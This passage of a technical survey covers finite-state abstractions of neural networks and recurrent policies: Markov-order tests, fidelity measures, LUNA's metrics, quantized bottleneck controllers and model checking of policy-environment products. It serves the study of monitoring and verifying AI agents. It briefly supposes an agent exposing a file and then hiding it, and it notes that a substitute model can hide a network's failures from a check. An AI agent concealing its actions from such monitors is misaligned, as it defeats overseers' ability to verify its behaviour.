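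Tiňo and colleagues measured how much training improves the predictions of models built from a network's clusters. On a sequence recorded from a chaotic laser, models built from untrained networks had a normalized prediction loss of 0.17, and training lowered it only to 0.14. On a language of nested pairs, where each symbol in the first half of a string determines one in the second half, training lowered the loss from 0.68 to 0.51, close to the minimum of 0.477. They recommend always using the untrained network as the baseline. An analyst can use clusters that existed before training to predict behavior, but those clusters can't support a claim that the network learned to represent those states.

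The hard case is also difficult to interpret, but because its four states emit such similar symbols. Knowing the hidden state exactly would reduce the loss by only about 0.019 nats per symbol, compared with always predicting the overall symbol frequencies. A network that had learned only those frequencies would have met the 0.02 stopping criterion. These networks may therefore have learned almost nothing about the hidden states, which would be a simpler explanation than Abdullah X's suggestion that the hard representation may be too smooth to form four regions.

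He also tested how much history helps predict the next cluster. In the easy case, using the current cluster instead of only the overall cluster frequencies reduced the loss on held-out sequences from 1.371 to 1.266 nats. Adding the previous cluster reduced it to 1.256 nats, a gain about a tenth as large. In the medium case, the two gains were 0.032 and 0.005 nats. In the hard case, the first gain was 0.0004 nats, and the additional history made predictions slightly worse. The cluster sequences in the easy and medium cases were therefore close to first-order Markov chains, but not exactly first-order.

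Finally, Abdullah X swapped activations between sequences to test whether the clusters mattered to the network's output. In the easy case, swapping in an activation from the same cluster changed the output distribution by a KL divergence of 0.009, while swapping in one from a different cluster changed it by 0.236. The corresponding divergences were 0.007 and 0.080 in the medium case, and 0.001 and 0.003 in the hard case. Replacing an activation with the center of a chosen cluster also moved the output towards the symbols of the corresponding hidden state, except in the hard case, where the wrong center worked almost as well. These interventions show that members of a cluster are nearly interchangeable for predicting the next symbol. They don't show that the members have the same longer-term future, which a Markov chain on the clusters would require.

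### Comparing first-order and second-order prediction

Comparing first-order and second-order models can test whether the abstract states are Markov even on a real system, where the correct states are unknown. The analyst fixes the abstraction function and estimates both models from the same traces. The first-order model predicts the next abstract state from the current one, and the second-order model also uses the previous one. The analyst then compares their average log loss on complete held-out traces. If the abstract states are Markov, the previous state adds no information about the next one once the current one is known, and the second-order model should do slightly worse because it has more probabilities to estimate.

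A first-order chain can be inadequate even if a second-order chain reduces the loss only slightly. For the eight-state process with unlimited data, moving from a first-order to a second-order chain on the four pairs lowers the loss by 7%, from 0.659 to 0.612 nats per step. But the first-order chain predicts an average of 36 steps to cross from the first pair to the last, while the second-order chain predicts the correct 60. Ordinary steps account for most of the average loss, whereas the crossing time depends on small errors that all push in the same direction. Similarly, the merged tool-call chain was accurate about average stays but badly wrong about long ones. It is therefore safer to calculate the property of interest with both models and compare the results.

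In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) fitted Markov chains of orders one to four to human labels marking each token of a text as faithful or hallucinated. Each extra order improved the log-likelihood by less than 0.35%, so he concluded that the first-order chain was sufficient. However, he measured these gains on the data used for fitting, and the eight-state example shows why a small percentage gain isn't enough to support that conclusion. Comparing the predicted lengths of hallucinated passages with the actual ones would test more directly whether longer memory matters.

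Significance tests don't solve this problem. With enough data they detect even trivial departures from the Markov property, which is why all of Itkin's higher orders were statistically significant. With too little data, the usual test is unreliable. It compares twice the log-likelihood ratio with a chi-square distribution, which is a large-sample approximation. When the choice is between first and second order, the distribution has L(L − 1)² degrees of freedom for L states, by the formula in *Alignment-Free Sequence Analysis and Applications* (2018). For 40 states that is 60,840, and most of the possible three-state sequences may never occur in the traces. *Exact test for Markov order* (2013) offers a test that does not depend on the approximation. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits chains to agent traces, instead uses a criterion that penalizes the second-order model for its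 extra parameters.

Squaring a Markov chain's one-step matrix gives its two-step probabilities, so a further check is to compare the squared matrix with the observed two-step moves. For the four pairs, the squared matrix gives a probability of 1/36 of moving from the first pair to the third in two steps, but the process cannot do this. In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) applied this check to language models. They recorded an activation at the end of each sentence of a model's written reasoning and assigned the sentences to a few hidden regimes. In models trained for reasoning, the squared matrix matched the observed two-step moves better than it did for shuffled sequences, and a comparison of Markov models of different orders usually favored first order. However, they had assigned the regimes with a model that already assumes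 first-order switching, which biased the labels towards passing these tests.

Both checks can miss longer memory. In the HMM with two random bits and a third that compares them, the previous bit alone does not help predict the next one, but the previous two together do. An analyst who stopped when one extra step brought no improvement would wrongly conclude that the sequence has no memory. The same problem arises over a much longer span when an agent retrieves a note it wrote 200 steps earlier.

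### Adding history, splitting states or fitting an HMM

The simplest remedy is to define the chain's state as the last k abstract states. The number of probabilities then grows exponentially with k. With 40 abstract states, a first-order chain has 1,560 free probabilities, a second-order chain 62,400 and a third-order chain about 2.5 million. In *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025), a detector based on such chains became less accurate as the order increased, because the counts were too sparse.

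Theoretical results are similar. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (2016) proves that for an HMM with n hidden states, a window of length proportional to log n is enough to keep the average prediction error below a chosen level. The amount of data needed grows exponentially with the window length, and because the bound is an average over time steps, errors at rare moments can still be large. *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory* (2024) balances the error from dropping older history against the error from sparse counts, which gives a window of log N / (2 log L) for N observations and L symbols. With a million observations, the window is about ten steps for two symbols but fewer than two steps for 40.

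Splitting states adds history only where the extra history changes the prediction. The algorithm in Shalizi and Shalizi's *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences* starts with a single state containing all histories and extends the histories one symbol at a time. If a longer history gives a significantly different distribution for the next symbol, the algorithm moves it to an existing state that matches, or to a new state if none does. It then keeps splitting states until the current state and the next symbol determine the next state.

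Their example of a process that suits this method emits As and Bs, always with an even number of Bs between consecutive As. An observer who sees only a fixed window of past symbols can't predict it perfectly, because a run of Bs can fill the window and hide whether the number so far is odd or even. But two states are enough, one for even and one for odd. The algorithm finds them from data if the process has finitely many predictive states and short histories can identify each of them.

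Even so, estimates are reliable only for histories of up to about log N / h steps, where N is the number of observations and h is the entropy per symbol. With 40 symbols, a million observations allow fewer than four steps in the worst case. Splitting states also does not always produce a small model. *Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains* (2016) notes that for some chains, the only groupings with the Markov property of a given order are those that keep every state separate or merge them all.

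An HMM with five hidden states and 40 visible abstract states has only 215 free transition and emission probabilities, compared with 62,400 for the second-order chain. It can also carry information over long periods, as in the example with As and Bs, and a model checker can analyze its hidden states as an ordinary DTMC. But an HMM is difficult to fit, because the analyst has to choose the number of hidden states, and the usual algorithm improves its estimates step by step and can settle on a poor solution. A monitor that uses the HMM must also update a belief after every observation, because the current abstract state no longer identifies the state of the model. If the system needs infinitely many belief states, a small HMM is only an approximation, and the analyst should run the same held-out tests on it as on the chain it replaces.

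Researchers who simulate molecules often lengthen the time step instead. If the process mixes within each group between observations, where in the group it started matters less. The step must be long compared with the time this mixing takes and short compared with the time the process spends in the group. Aristoff and colleagues warn that a single step length may not satisfy both conditions for every group. Longer steps also leave fewer transitions to count in each trace and can miss brief events, such as an agent exposing a file and then hiding it.

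Aristoff and colleagues prefer to keep the short step and fit a separate matrix for each kind of question. For the crossing time, they restart the eight-state process in the first pair whenever it reaches the last pair, and calculate the transition probabilities from this restarted process. The resulting four-state chain gives the correct average of 60 steps, although the pairs are still not Markov. The method requires traces that represent the restarted process, or a way to reweight other traces to match it. A matrix fitted for this average can still give the wrong probability of an unusually long crossing.

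## Measuring how well the finite model predicts the network

A chain with a single abstract state always has the Markov property, but it predicts nothing about the network. So besides testing for the Markov property, the analyst has to measure fidelity, which is how closely the finite model's predictions match the system's behavior. There are several measures of fidelity, and a model can score almost perfectly on one and still be useless for a safety question.

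### Agreement on labels

The simplest measure is the share of test inputs to which the finite model F and the network R give the same label:

agreement = (number of inputs x with F(x) = R(x)) / (number of inputs)

Suppose an agent does something unsafe in 100 of 10,000 runs. A model that labels every run safe is correct for 99% of runs but predicts none of the unsafe ones. A model that correctly flags 80 of the unsafe runs and wrongly flags 150 safe ones is far more useful, but it is correct for only 98.3% of runs.

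Label agreement also ignores differences in probability. If a chain correctly gives every run a 1% risk, "safe" is always the more likely label, so the chain scores the same 99% as one that gives every run zero risk. For rare events, the analyst should compare probabilities, or report separately how many unsafe runs the chain labels correctly and how many safe runs it labels unsafe.

The percentages that Wang and colleagues reported for DeepSeer's 40-state models measure label agreement:

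| Task | Agreement, training data | Agreement, test data | Network's own test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic comments | 99.88% | 99.88% | 89% |
| Insincere questions | 97.30% | 97.04% | 89.07% |
| News topics | 86.28% | 85.59% | 87.68% |

On the toxicity data, DeepSeer's model disagrees with the network on 0.12% of texts, which is too few for the unbalanced labels alone to explain. A model that always gave the common label would disagree on about 8%, if the network gives that label about as often as it occurs in the training data.

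The news result is weaker than it looks because the abstracted model could disagree with the network on every article the network gets wrong. The network misclassifies 12.3% of the test articles, and the model disagrees with it on 14.4%. For a debugging tool, agreement measured on the network's errors alone would be more informative.

None of these figures is evidence about transition probabilities, because the abstracted model that Wang and colleagues tested has no transition matrix.

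### Probabilities, unfamiliar states and timing

Two systems can agree on the most likely next symbol and still give it very different probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the network's whole distribution p with the finite model's distribution q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the network's distribution from the finite model's is infinite if the finite model gives zero probability to a symbol that the network can produce. The Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds ln 2 because it compares each distribution with the average of the two.

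Rare symbols contribute little to either measure. If the network takes an unsafe action with probability 0.01 at each step and the model predicts 0.001, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.014 nats. Predicting a 58–42 split between two harmless actions that the network chooses equally often gives almost the same divergence, 0.013 nats. But over 50 steps, the model predicts a 5% chance of at least one unsafe action, while the actual chance is 39%.

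Perplexity measures how well a chain predicts held-out traces. It is the exponential of the average log loss per step, so a perplexity of 5 corresponds to a uniform choice among five next states. Coarse partitions have an unfair advantage because the next state is easier to predict when there are fewer states. The one-state chain has a perplexity of 1, the best possible. Perplexities are therefore comparable only between chains on the same abstract states, unless the analyst converts each chain's predictions into predictions of the network's visible output.

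The share of test steps that reach an unseen state or use an unseen transition measures how often the chain lacks data for a prediction. When the states are clusters, every vector is assigned to one, so the analyst needs a rule for deciding which vectors are unfamiliar. *LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023), a framework for analyzing language models through Markov chains, uses a cutoff based on the largest distance from a cluster center in the training data. A low share of unseen states doesn't mean the probabilities are right, and the one-state chain again gets a perfect score.

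For a safety question, the most direct check is the time to reach the event. For several values of k, the analyst calculates the chain's probability of reaching the event within k steps and compares it with the share of held-out runs that reached it within that many steps. Comparing only the mean times would have missed the error in the merged tool-call chain.

This check needs many runs. Ten unsafe events in 1,000 runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%, which is too wide to tell a chain that predicts 0.6% from one that predicts 1.7%. A chain that predicts one event well may still predict another badly.

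### Compression and distinction

High next-step accuracy is possible without tracking the state at all, because different states often allow the same next step. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. The state is the number of disks in each column, and a move is legal unless its column is full. With 1,000 rows, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes valid predictions in more than 99% of states.

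The Myhill–Nerode theorem implies that for any two states of a minimal automaton, some continuation is accepted from one state but not the other. Even the shortest such continuation may be long, so Vafa and colleagues compare continuations of many steps. They count a continuation as accepted by the network if the network assigns each of its tokens a probability above a threshold, usually 0.01.

The compression test uses pairs of sequences that lead to the same state. A continuation that the network accepts after one sequence but not the other is an error, and compression precision is the average share of pairs without one. The distinction test uses pairs of sequences that lead to different states, along with the shortest continuations that are valid after only one of them. Distinction recall is the share of these continuations that the network also accepts after the correct sequence only,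 and it is zero for the random player. Distinction precision is the share of the network's own separating continuations that really separate the two states.

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan, where the correct automaton comes from a map with 4,580 intersections. They trained on shortest paths, on shortest paths with random changes to street lengths, and on random walks:

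| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three networks had the same next-turn accuracy to two decimal places. Without detours, at least 96% of each network's routes were valid. When random legal turns replaced 10% of the predicted turns, the two networks trained on shortest paths almost always failed, as one might have expected from their low scores on the other tests.

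Vafa and colleagues found similar gaps when they tested language models from 2023 and 2024 on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but had a compression precision of 0.21. The highest compression precision among the eight models was 0.53.

They concluded that the taxi networks were far from having recovered the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, re-examined the network trained on random walks and found an accurate map inside it. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the current intersection from the activations at one layer with at least 90% accuracy. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected from the compression test, the activations after both routes indicated the correct shared intersection, including the 94 pairs on which the network failed the test. The failures came from difficult rides during which the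 network's record of its position became weak and noisy.

An automaton built from the accurate internal map would never predict an illegal turn, but the network made one on 8.5% of rides between randomly chosen points. Those turns count as errors when the automaton is used to model the network's behavior. Even when the right states are found inside a network, it may not always follow the transitions between them.

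More training and different objectives improve the scores without making them perfect. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a standard transformer on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one and measured a compression score of 0.65. The score rose to 0.71 when they also trained the network to predict its own next hidden state. A network trained with a third method scored only 0.32 on compression but handled detours slightly better than the standard transformer, with 87% valid routes against 85%. The two tests can therefore rank networks differently.

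The same comparison can test an abstraction function, now with the network as the standard. The analyst picks two histories that end in the same abstract state, samples many continuations of each from the network, and compares their distributions. A difference larger than sampling noise means the state is too coarse. If histories in two different states always have the same distribution of continuations, the analyst can merge the states. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) applies a similar idea to internal activity. It scores distinction by how little the sets of active neurons overlap for prompts that lead to different states.

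### LUNA's twelve measures

Song and colleagues fitted chains and HMMs to the hidden vectors of three language models, Alpaca-7b, Llama2-7b and CodeLlama-13b-Instruct, with 180 combinations of settings. They attached a score to each abstract state or transition, such as the estimated truthfulness of the answers that pass through it, and used the scores to detect false answers, faulty code and unusual or adversarial inputs. They then calculated how twelve quality measures correlated with detection performance (the area under the curve) across settings, for ten combinations of model and task:

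| What it assesses | Measure | Meaning | Lowest and highest correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States | Succinctness | Number of abstract states relative to concrete ones | −0.38 to 0.48 |
| States | Coverage | Unseen states and transitions in test data | −0.33 to 0.42 |
| States | Sensitivity | Share of vectors that change state after a small perturbation | −0.09 to 0.20 |
| Transitions | Sink states | How often a state leads only to itself | −0.20 to 0.64 |
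| Transitions | Stationary distribution entropy | Distance from a midpoint between predictable and random transitions | −0.44 to 0.56 |
| Transitions | Perplexity | Difference in perplexity between normal and abnormal data | −0.08 to 0.90 |
| Scores | Preciseness | How closely abstract scores match concrete ones | 0.81 to 1.00 |
| Scores | Semantics entropy | Randomness of the scores | −0.59 to 0.97 |
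| Scores over time | Instant value trend | How close the score comes to the correct value at any step | −0.57 to −0.03 |
| Scores over time | n-gram value trend | The same over n consecutive steps | −0.75 to 0.60 |
| Scores over time | n-gram derivative trend | How steadily scores rise or fall | −0.65 to 0.48 |
| Scores over time | Surprise | How much the next score changes the estimate for the current state | −0.23 to 0.88 |

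Only preciseness had a strong correlation in all ten cases. Perplexity had a positive correlation in every case except Alpaca's answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For most of the other measures, the correlation was positive in some cases and negative in others.

Preciseness and perplexity, the two measures that correlated with detection performance, are both close to measures of detection itself. Preciseness compares the states' scores with the values that the detector is meant to recover. Perplexity, as Song and colleagues use it here, measures how differently the chain treats normal and abnormal data, which is almost the definition of a good detector. These correlations are therefore weak evidence that the chain predicts what the language model will do next. Coverage is closer to a measure of fidelity, and it had no consistent relationship with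 detection.

Song and colleagues suggest choosing settings with the measures that correlate best. For detecting false answers and faulty code, they combined preciseness, semantics entropy, succinctness and perplexity, and used the combination to pick a setting with the highest detection performance on all four coding tasks. But they chose these measures partly from results on the same tasks, so the method still needs testing on new tasks.

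### Which inputs to test on

Every fidelity score depends on the test inputs. When Beckmann and colleagues kept the initial routes of the compression test fixed and moved the destination farther away, the same network's score fell from 0.983 to 0.167.

A simplified model can match a network almost perfectly on familiar inputs but fail to match it on new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on nested brackets. They simplified the vectors that determine which earlier positions the network attends to, either by clustering them or by keeping only a few dimensions. On bracket patterns from training, four dimensions were enough to reproduce nearly all of the network's predictions. On new patterns, the network was still almost perfect, but the simplified versions often gave different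 answers.

A simplified model can also be more accurate than the original network. When Friedman and colleagues made the network attend to only one position at a time, its accuracy rose slightly on brackets nested more deeply than in training. In safety work, a substitute of this kind would hide failures. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports more encouraging results from 270 models trained on parenthesis strings. A model's internal representations of familiar strings helped to predict which rule it would apply to unfamiliar ones. An analyst could use these representations to choose test inputs, but would still have to run the tests.

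Perturbed inputs need a separate score, for which the analyst makes the same change to the input of the network and the finite model and checks whether their outputs change in the same way. LUNA's sensitivity measure counts only how often the abstract state changes, and Song and colleagues treat a lower value as better. But if a small perturbation makes the network do something unsafe, the abstract state should change too. Agreement matters most on the perturbations that alter the network's output, which may be a small minority.

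### How many states to use

Adding states lets the model separate histories with different futures, but it leaves fewer observations for each transition. In DeepSeer, label agreement rose with the number of states up to about 40 and then leveled off. In LUNA, detection with clustered states improved up to about 1,000 states and then declined. With a grid, detection improved at first and then fell to chance, probably because new traces rarely repeated a recorded transition.

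These numbers do not transfer to other purposes. A model with forty states may preserve a classifier's labels but predict the wrong time to failure. Friedman and colleagues' four dimensions would likewise have seemed sufficient in tests on familiar patterns alone. The analyst should choose the number of states by measuring the error in the property of interest on held-out traces that include the conditions of use, and then measure the final error on a separate set of traces.

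### What to report

- The abstraction function, the number of states, and the number of traces used for choosing the states, fitting the transitions and final testing, with no run in more than one set.
- The source and length of the test traces, and how they differ from the training traces.
- The score of a model that always gives the most common answer, next to every agreement figure.
- The number of rare events in the test runs, how many the model predicted, and its false alarms.
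- The share of test steps with an unseen state or transition.
- Predicted and observed probabilities of the event within several time limits, with confidence intervals.
- Separate results for perturbed inputs and for runs longer than those in training.

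## Verifying recurrent policies together with their environment

An agent's trace depends on both its policy and its environment, and so far the finite model has had to represent both. In many planning and control problems, the analyst already has an exact model of the environment, such as a grid with a moving obstacle, and only the policy is a neural network. The finite model then needs to replace only the policy's memory.

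The environment is often a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives an observation O(s) instead of the state s, and several states can produce the same observation. A recurrent policy therefore keeps a hidden vector that summarizes earlier observations. A finite-state controller can replace the recurrent policy, using a small set of memory nodes instead of the vector. In node n, after observation z, the controller takes action a with probability δ(a | n, z) and moves to node n′ with probability η(n′ | n, z).

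### The product of controller and environment

Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two in the standard way. Each state of the product is a pair ⟨s, n⟩ of an environment state and a memory node, and its transition probabilities are

T(⟨s′, n′⟩ | ⟨s, n⟩) = η(n′ | n, z) Σₐ δ(a | n, z) P(s′ | s, a), with z = O(s),

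where P(s′ | s, a) comes from the environment. The environment's next state depends only on s and a, the controller's choices depend only on n and z, and s determines z. The pairs therefore form a DTMC by construction. The analyst doesn't have to test the Markov property or estimate any probabilities from traces.

Suppose a robot has to carry a package from room A to room B and drop it there, but the rooms look identical. The action "move" takes the robot to the other room with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it where it is. The action "drop" delivers the package in B and breaks it in A. A robot without memory must behave the same way in both rooms. If it moves with probability p at each step and otherwise drops, it delivers the package with probability 0.9p/(1 + 0.8p), which is below 0.5 for every p below 1. If p is 1, it never drops the package.

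A controller with two memory nodes does much better. In node 1 it moves and switches to node 2, and in node 2 it drops. It succeeds whenever the first move succeeds, so the probability of delivery is 0.9.

Extracted controllers can also have random memory updates. If this one switches to node 2 after only 80% of its moves, the product has these transitions:

| From | A, node 1 | A, node 2 | B, node 1 | B, node 2 | Delivered | Broken |
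| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, node 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| B, node 1 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| A, node 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, node 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The entry 0.72, for example, is 0.8 × 0.9. Let x and y be the probabilities of delivery from node 1 in rooms A and B. Then x = 0.72 + 0.02x + 0.18y and y = 0.08 + 0.18x + 0.02y, which gives x ≈ 0.776. The requirement P≥0.85 [F delivered] holds for the first controller and fails for the second.

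The product has at most as many states as the number of environment states times the number of memory nodes. If the recurrent network replaced the controller, the memory state n would be continuous, so researchers usually estimate the network's own performance by simulation.

### Quantized bottlenecks

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, obtain a finite memory by making the network's own memory discrete. They run a trained policy, record its hidden vectors and train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each vector into a short code and then reconstructs the vector from the code. Each unit of the code can only be −1, 0 or 1. They insert the autoencoder into the policy's recurrent loop, so that the hidden vector passes through the code at every step. A second autoencoder does the same for features of the observation,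 such as a game screen. If reconstruction errors change the policy's behavior, they fine-tune the combined network to match the original's action probabilities.

The codes become the states of a Moore machine, a finite automaton with an action attached to each state. Koul and colleagues read the machine's transitions from recorded runs and then minimize the machine. A code of 64 units has about 3 × 10³⁰ possible values, but a policy for the Atari game Pong used only 380 of them.

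They first tried the method where they knew the right answer, and recovered the minimal automaton for six of the seven Tomita languages. On six Atari games, with 64 code units for memory and 100 for the observation, they got these results:

| Game | Score of original network | Score of machine | States before minimizing | States after | Distinct observations after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
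| Pong | 21 | 21 | 380 | 4 | 12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 49 | 33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 | 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,335 | 1,495 | 8 | 29 |

The losses in Breakout and Space Invaders came from rare situations. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first board. The quantized policy didn't press it and ran out of time. Koul and colleagues had added random actions to the training runs to make them more varied, but the autoencoders still reconstructed these situations badly. The autoencoders were trained to reduce their average error, and rare states contribute little to that average.

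### How minimizing a machine can mislead

Koul and colleagues concluded from the minimal machines that the Pong policy needed no memory, because each observation led to the same state regardless of the current state. The Bowling and Freeway machines had only one distinct observation, so those policies ignored the screen. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) studied the full machines in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* and reached a different conclusion about Pong.

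They looked for decision points, states from which different observations lead to different next states. They removed the branches at these points one at a time, starting with the least used, and sent the policy down the most frequent branch instead. They kept each removal unless the score fell by more than a set tolerance. The table gives the results for three classic control tasks, which involve randomness, and three of their seven Atari games, which do not. Higher scores are better.

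| Task | States, full machine | Decision points | Score | Decision points after pruning | Score after pruning | States, minimal machine | Score, minimal machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole | 7 | 6 | 500 | 2 | 500 | 3 | 500 |
| Acrobot | 12 | 9 | −77.1 | 2 | −80.7 | 3 | −80 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,389 | 249 | 204.9 | 230 | 197.3 | 19 | 147 |
| Pong | 384 | 2 | 21 | 0 | 21 | 4 | 21 |
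| Boxing | 1,274 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 19 | 100 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 | 102 | 1,820 | 0 | 1,820 | 30 | 1,820 |

In all seven Atari games, pruning removed every decision point without lowering the score, leaving a fixed list of actions that doesn't depend on the screen. One Pong policy chose among three loops once per round, based on tiny differences in the ball's position between odd and even rounds, but one loop alone worked just as well.

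A deterministic game played by a deterministic policy shows the same screens in the same order every time. A rule that maps screens to actions, which needs no memory, can therefore produce the same play as a list of actions by time step, which needs no observations. Recorded runs of such a game are not enough to determine which of the two the network would follow if the screens changed.

In Boxing, minimization reduced the machine from 1,274 states with no decision points to 19 states that are all decision points. This is probably because the recorded runs fill only a small part of the table of states and observations, and an algorithm for minimizing incomplete tables can fill the empty cells in whatever way allows the most merging. A merged state combines the observations of all its members, so it can have branches that the full machine never had. The minimal machine still reproduces the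 recorded runs, but its response to a new combination of state and observation is a by-product of the merging. This may also explain the lower score in Lunar Lander, where randomness keeps producing new combinations and the minimal machine scored 147 instead of 204.9. The full machine is therefore safer to use for verification.

The control policies did use their observations. The pruned CartPole machine mostly alternates between pushing left and right, and switches mainly according to the pole's velocity. But when Danesh and colleagues tried randomized versions of Atari games, different episodes passed through largely different states, and the machines were no longer easy to analyze. Finding small machines for deterministic games is therefore weak evidence that a policy for a random environment will also have a small machine.

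### Extraction, verification and repair

A Moore machine alone is not enough to establish that a policy is safe, because whether "left" is a safe action depends on what is to the left. *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2021) combines the extracted machine with a POMDP and uses the result to improve the policy.

One method first computes a policy for the environment as if the agent could see its state, then trains a recurrent network on runs generated from that policy. It adds a quantized bottleneck to the network, builds a controller from the codes that occur, and checks the product of controller and environment with PRISM or Storm. If the property fails, the model checker's results identify the pairs of memory node and environment state from which success is too unlikely. These critical pairs serve as the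 counterexample.

The remedy depends on how random the controller's choices are at the critical pairs. Carr and colleagues measure this by the average entropy, scaled so that 0 means one action is certain and 1 means all actions are equally likely. If the average exceeds a threshold such as 0.5, they treat the choices as arbitrary and retrain the network on new runs that start from the critical states. Otherwise they enlarge the bottleneck, which allows more memory nodes.

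In the two-room example, a one-node controller that always moves has zero entropy and never delivers the package, so the test correctly indicates a need for more memory. But a one-node controller that moves or drops with equal probability has an entropy of 1, so the test would indicate a need for retraining, even though no one-node controller can reach a 50% success rate. Carr and colleagues also measured higher entropy in controllers with less memory when the network had plenty of training data. High entropy can therefore be a sign of too little memory as well as too little data.

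The main benchmark is a robot that has to cross a square grid without hitting fixed obstacles or one that moves at random. On a 4 × 4 grid, the extracted controller succeeded with probability 0.92, against 0.93 for PRISM-POMDP, a tool that searches for a near-optimal policy directly. From 5 × 5 upwards, PRISM-POMDP ran out of memory. The extraction method reached 0.97 on a 30 × 30 grid, with about four million states, after 17 hours, but timed out at 40 × 40. Model checking was a small part of the running time, taking 2 of 312 seconds on the 5 × 5 grid, while training took 206.

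The controllers were not always close to the best possible. In a 4 × 4 delivery task on slippery ground, the basic method reached 0.80, while PRISM-POMDP reached 0.90. Building the task's logical specification into the training data raised the extracted controller's figure to 0.85. The general problem is undecidable, so no method can find a satisfactory policy in every case where one exists. A failed search therefore doesn't show that the task is impossible.

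Taking the memory structure from the network instead of designing it by hand can greatly reduce a controller's expected cost. *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) presented an earlier version of the method with handcrafted memory updates. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) compared the two approaches on a 25 × 25 grid where the robot can tell only whether it has reached the goal. The handcrafted controller had 24 memory nodes and an expected cost of 531, while the extracted one had 16 nodes and a cost of 35.

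### Larger environments and uncertain ones

Lexpop, a 2026 system by Hudák and colleagues, trains the network by reinforcement learning on fast simulations of the known POMDP. It can extract a controller in two ways. One merges recorded histories with similar futures, much like Dong and colleagues' method for text classifiers. The other trains a second network to imitate the policy's actions while storing its memory as one of N nodes. The analyst chooses N directly, whereas each extra unit in a three-valued bottleneck triples the number of possible codes.

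The next table compares success probabilities on three large problems. SAYNT is a leading solver that searches for controllers without a neural network.

| Problem | Environment states | SAYNT controller, exact | Network, simulated | Controller from merged histories, exact | Controller from imitation, exact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intercept | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
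| Evade | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The controllers produced by imitation had only three memory nodes each. SAYNT did better on a smaller problem with 11,000 states, where it could make full use of the model.

Lexpop can also handle uncertainty about the environment if the analyst can list the environment's possible versions. After each extraction, a verification tool finds the version in which the controller does worst, and training continues with that version included. For a family of 3,200 drone problems, the resulting controllers had a typical worst-case success probability of 0.59. The competing method reached 0.01, although Hudák and colleagues had to restrict it to a single memory node because its calculations were too slow. The guarantee covers all the listed versions but no others.

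A three-node controller is not always enough. In one large obstacle-avoidance family, the gap between the network and the controller widened as the network improved. Hudák and colleagues attribute this gap to the limit on memory rather than to poor training, because the imitating network matched the original when they let it keep a continuous memory.

### The controller and the original network

Model checking the product proves a property of the extracted controller, but Carr and colleagues state that the guarantees do not directly carry over to the original network. The simulated figures for Lexpop's networks come from 512 runs per evaluation. Even if all 512 runs ended safely, the policy's failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

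A controller can perform worse or better than the network it was extracted from. In Breakout, the quantized policy failed at a moment that the original handled correctly. The opposite case is more dangerous, because a controller that leaves out the network's mistakes, as Omlin and Giles's smallest automata did, can pass a check that the network would fail. Proving the property for the network itself requires the sound bounds described earlier, which are practical only for small recurrent networks.

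Deploying the controller in place of the network removes this gap, because the model checker analyzed the same table that chooses the actions. The table can be small. The drone controller has 2,667 entries, one for each combination of its three memory nodes and 889 possible observations. The controller performs worse than the network, by three percentage points for the drone but by almost half the score in Breakout.

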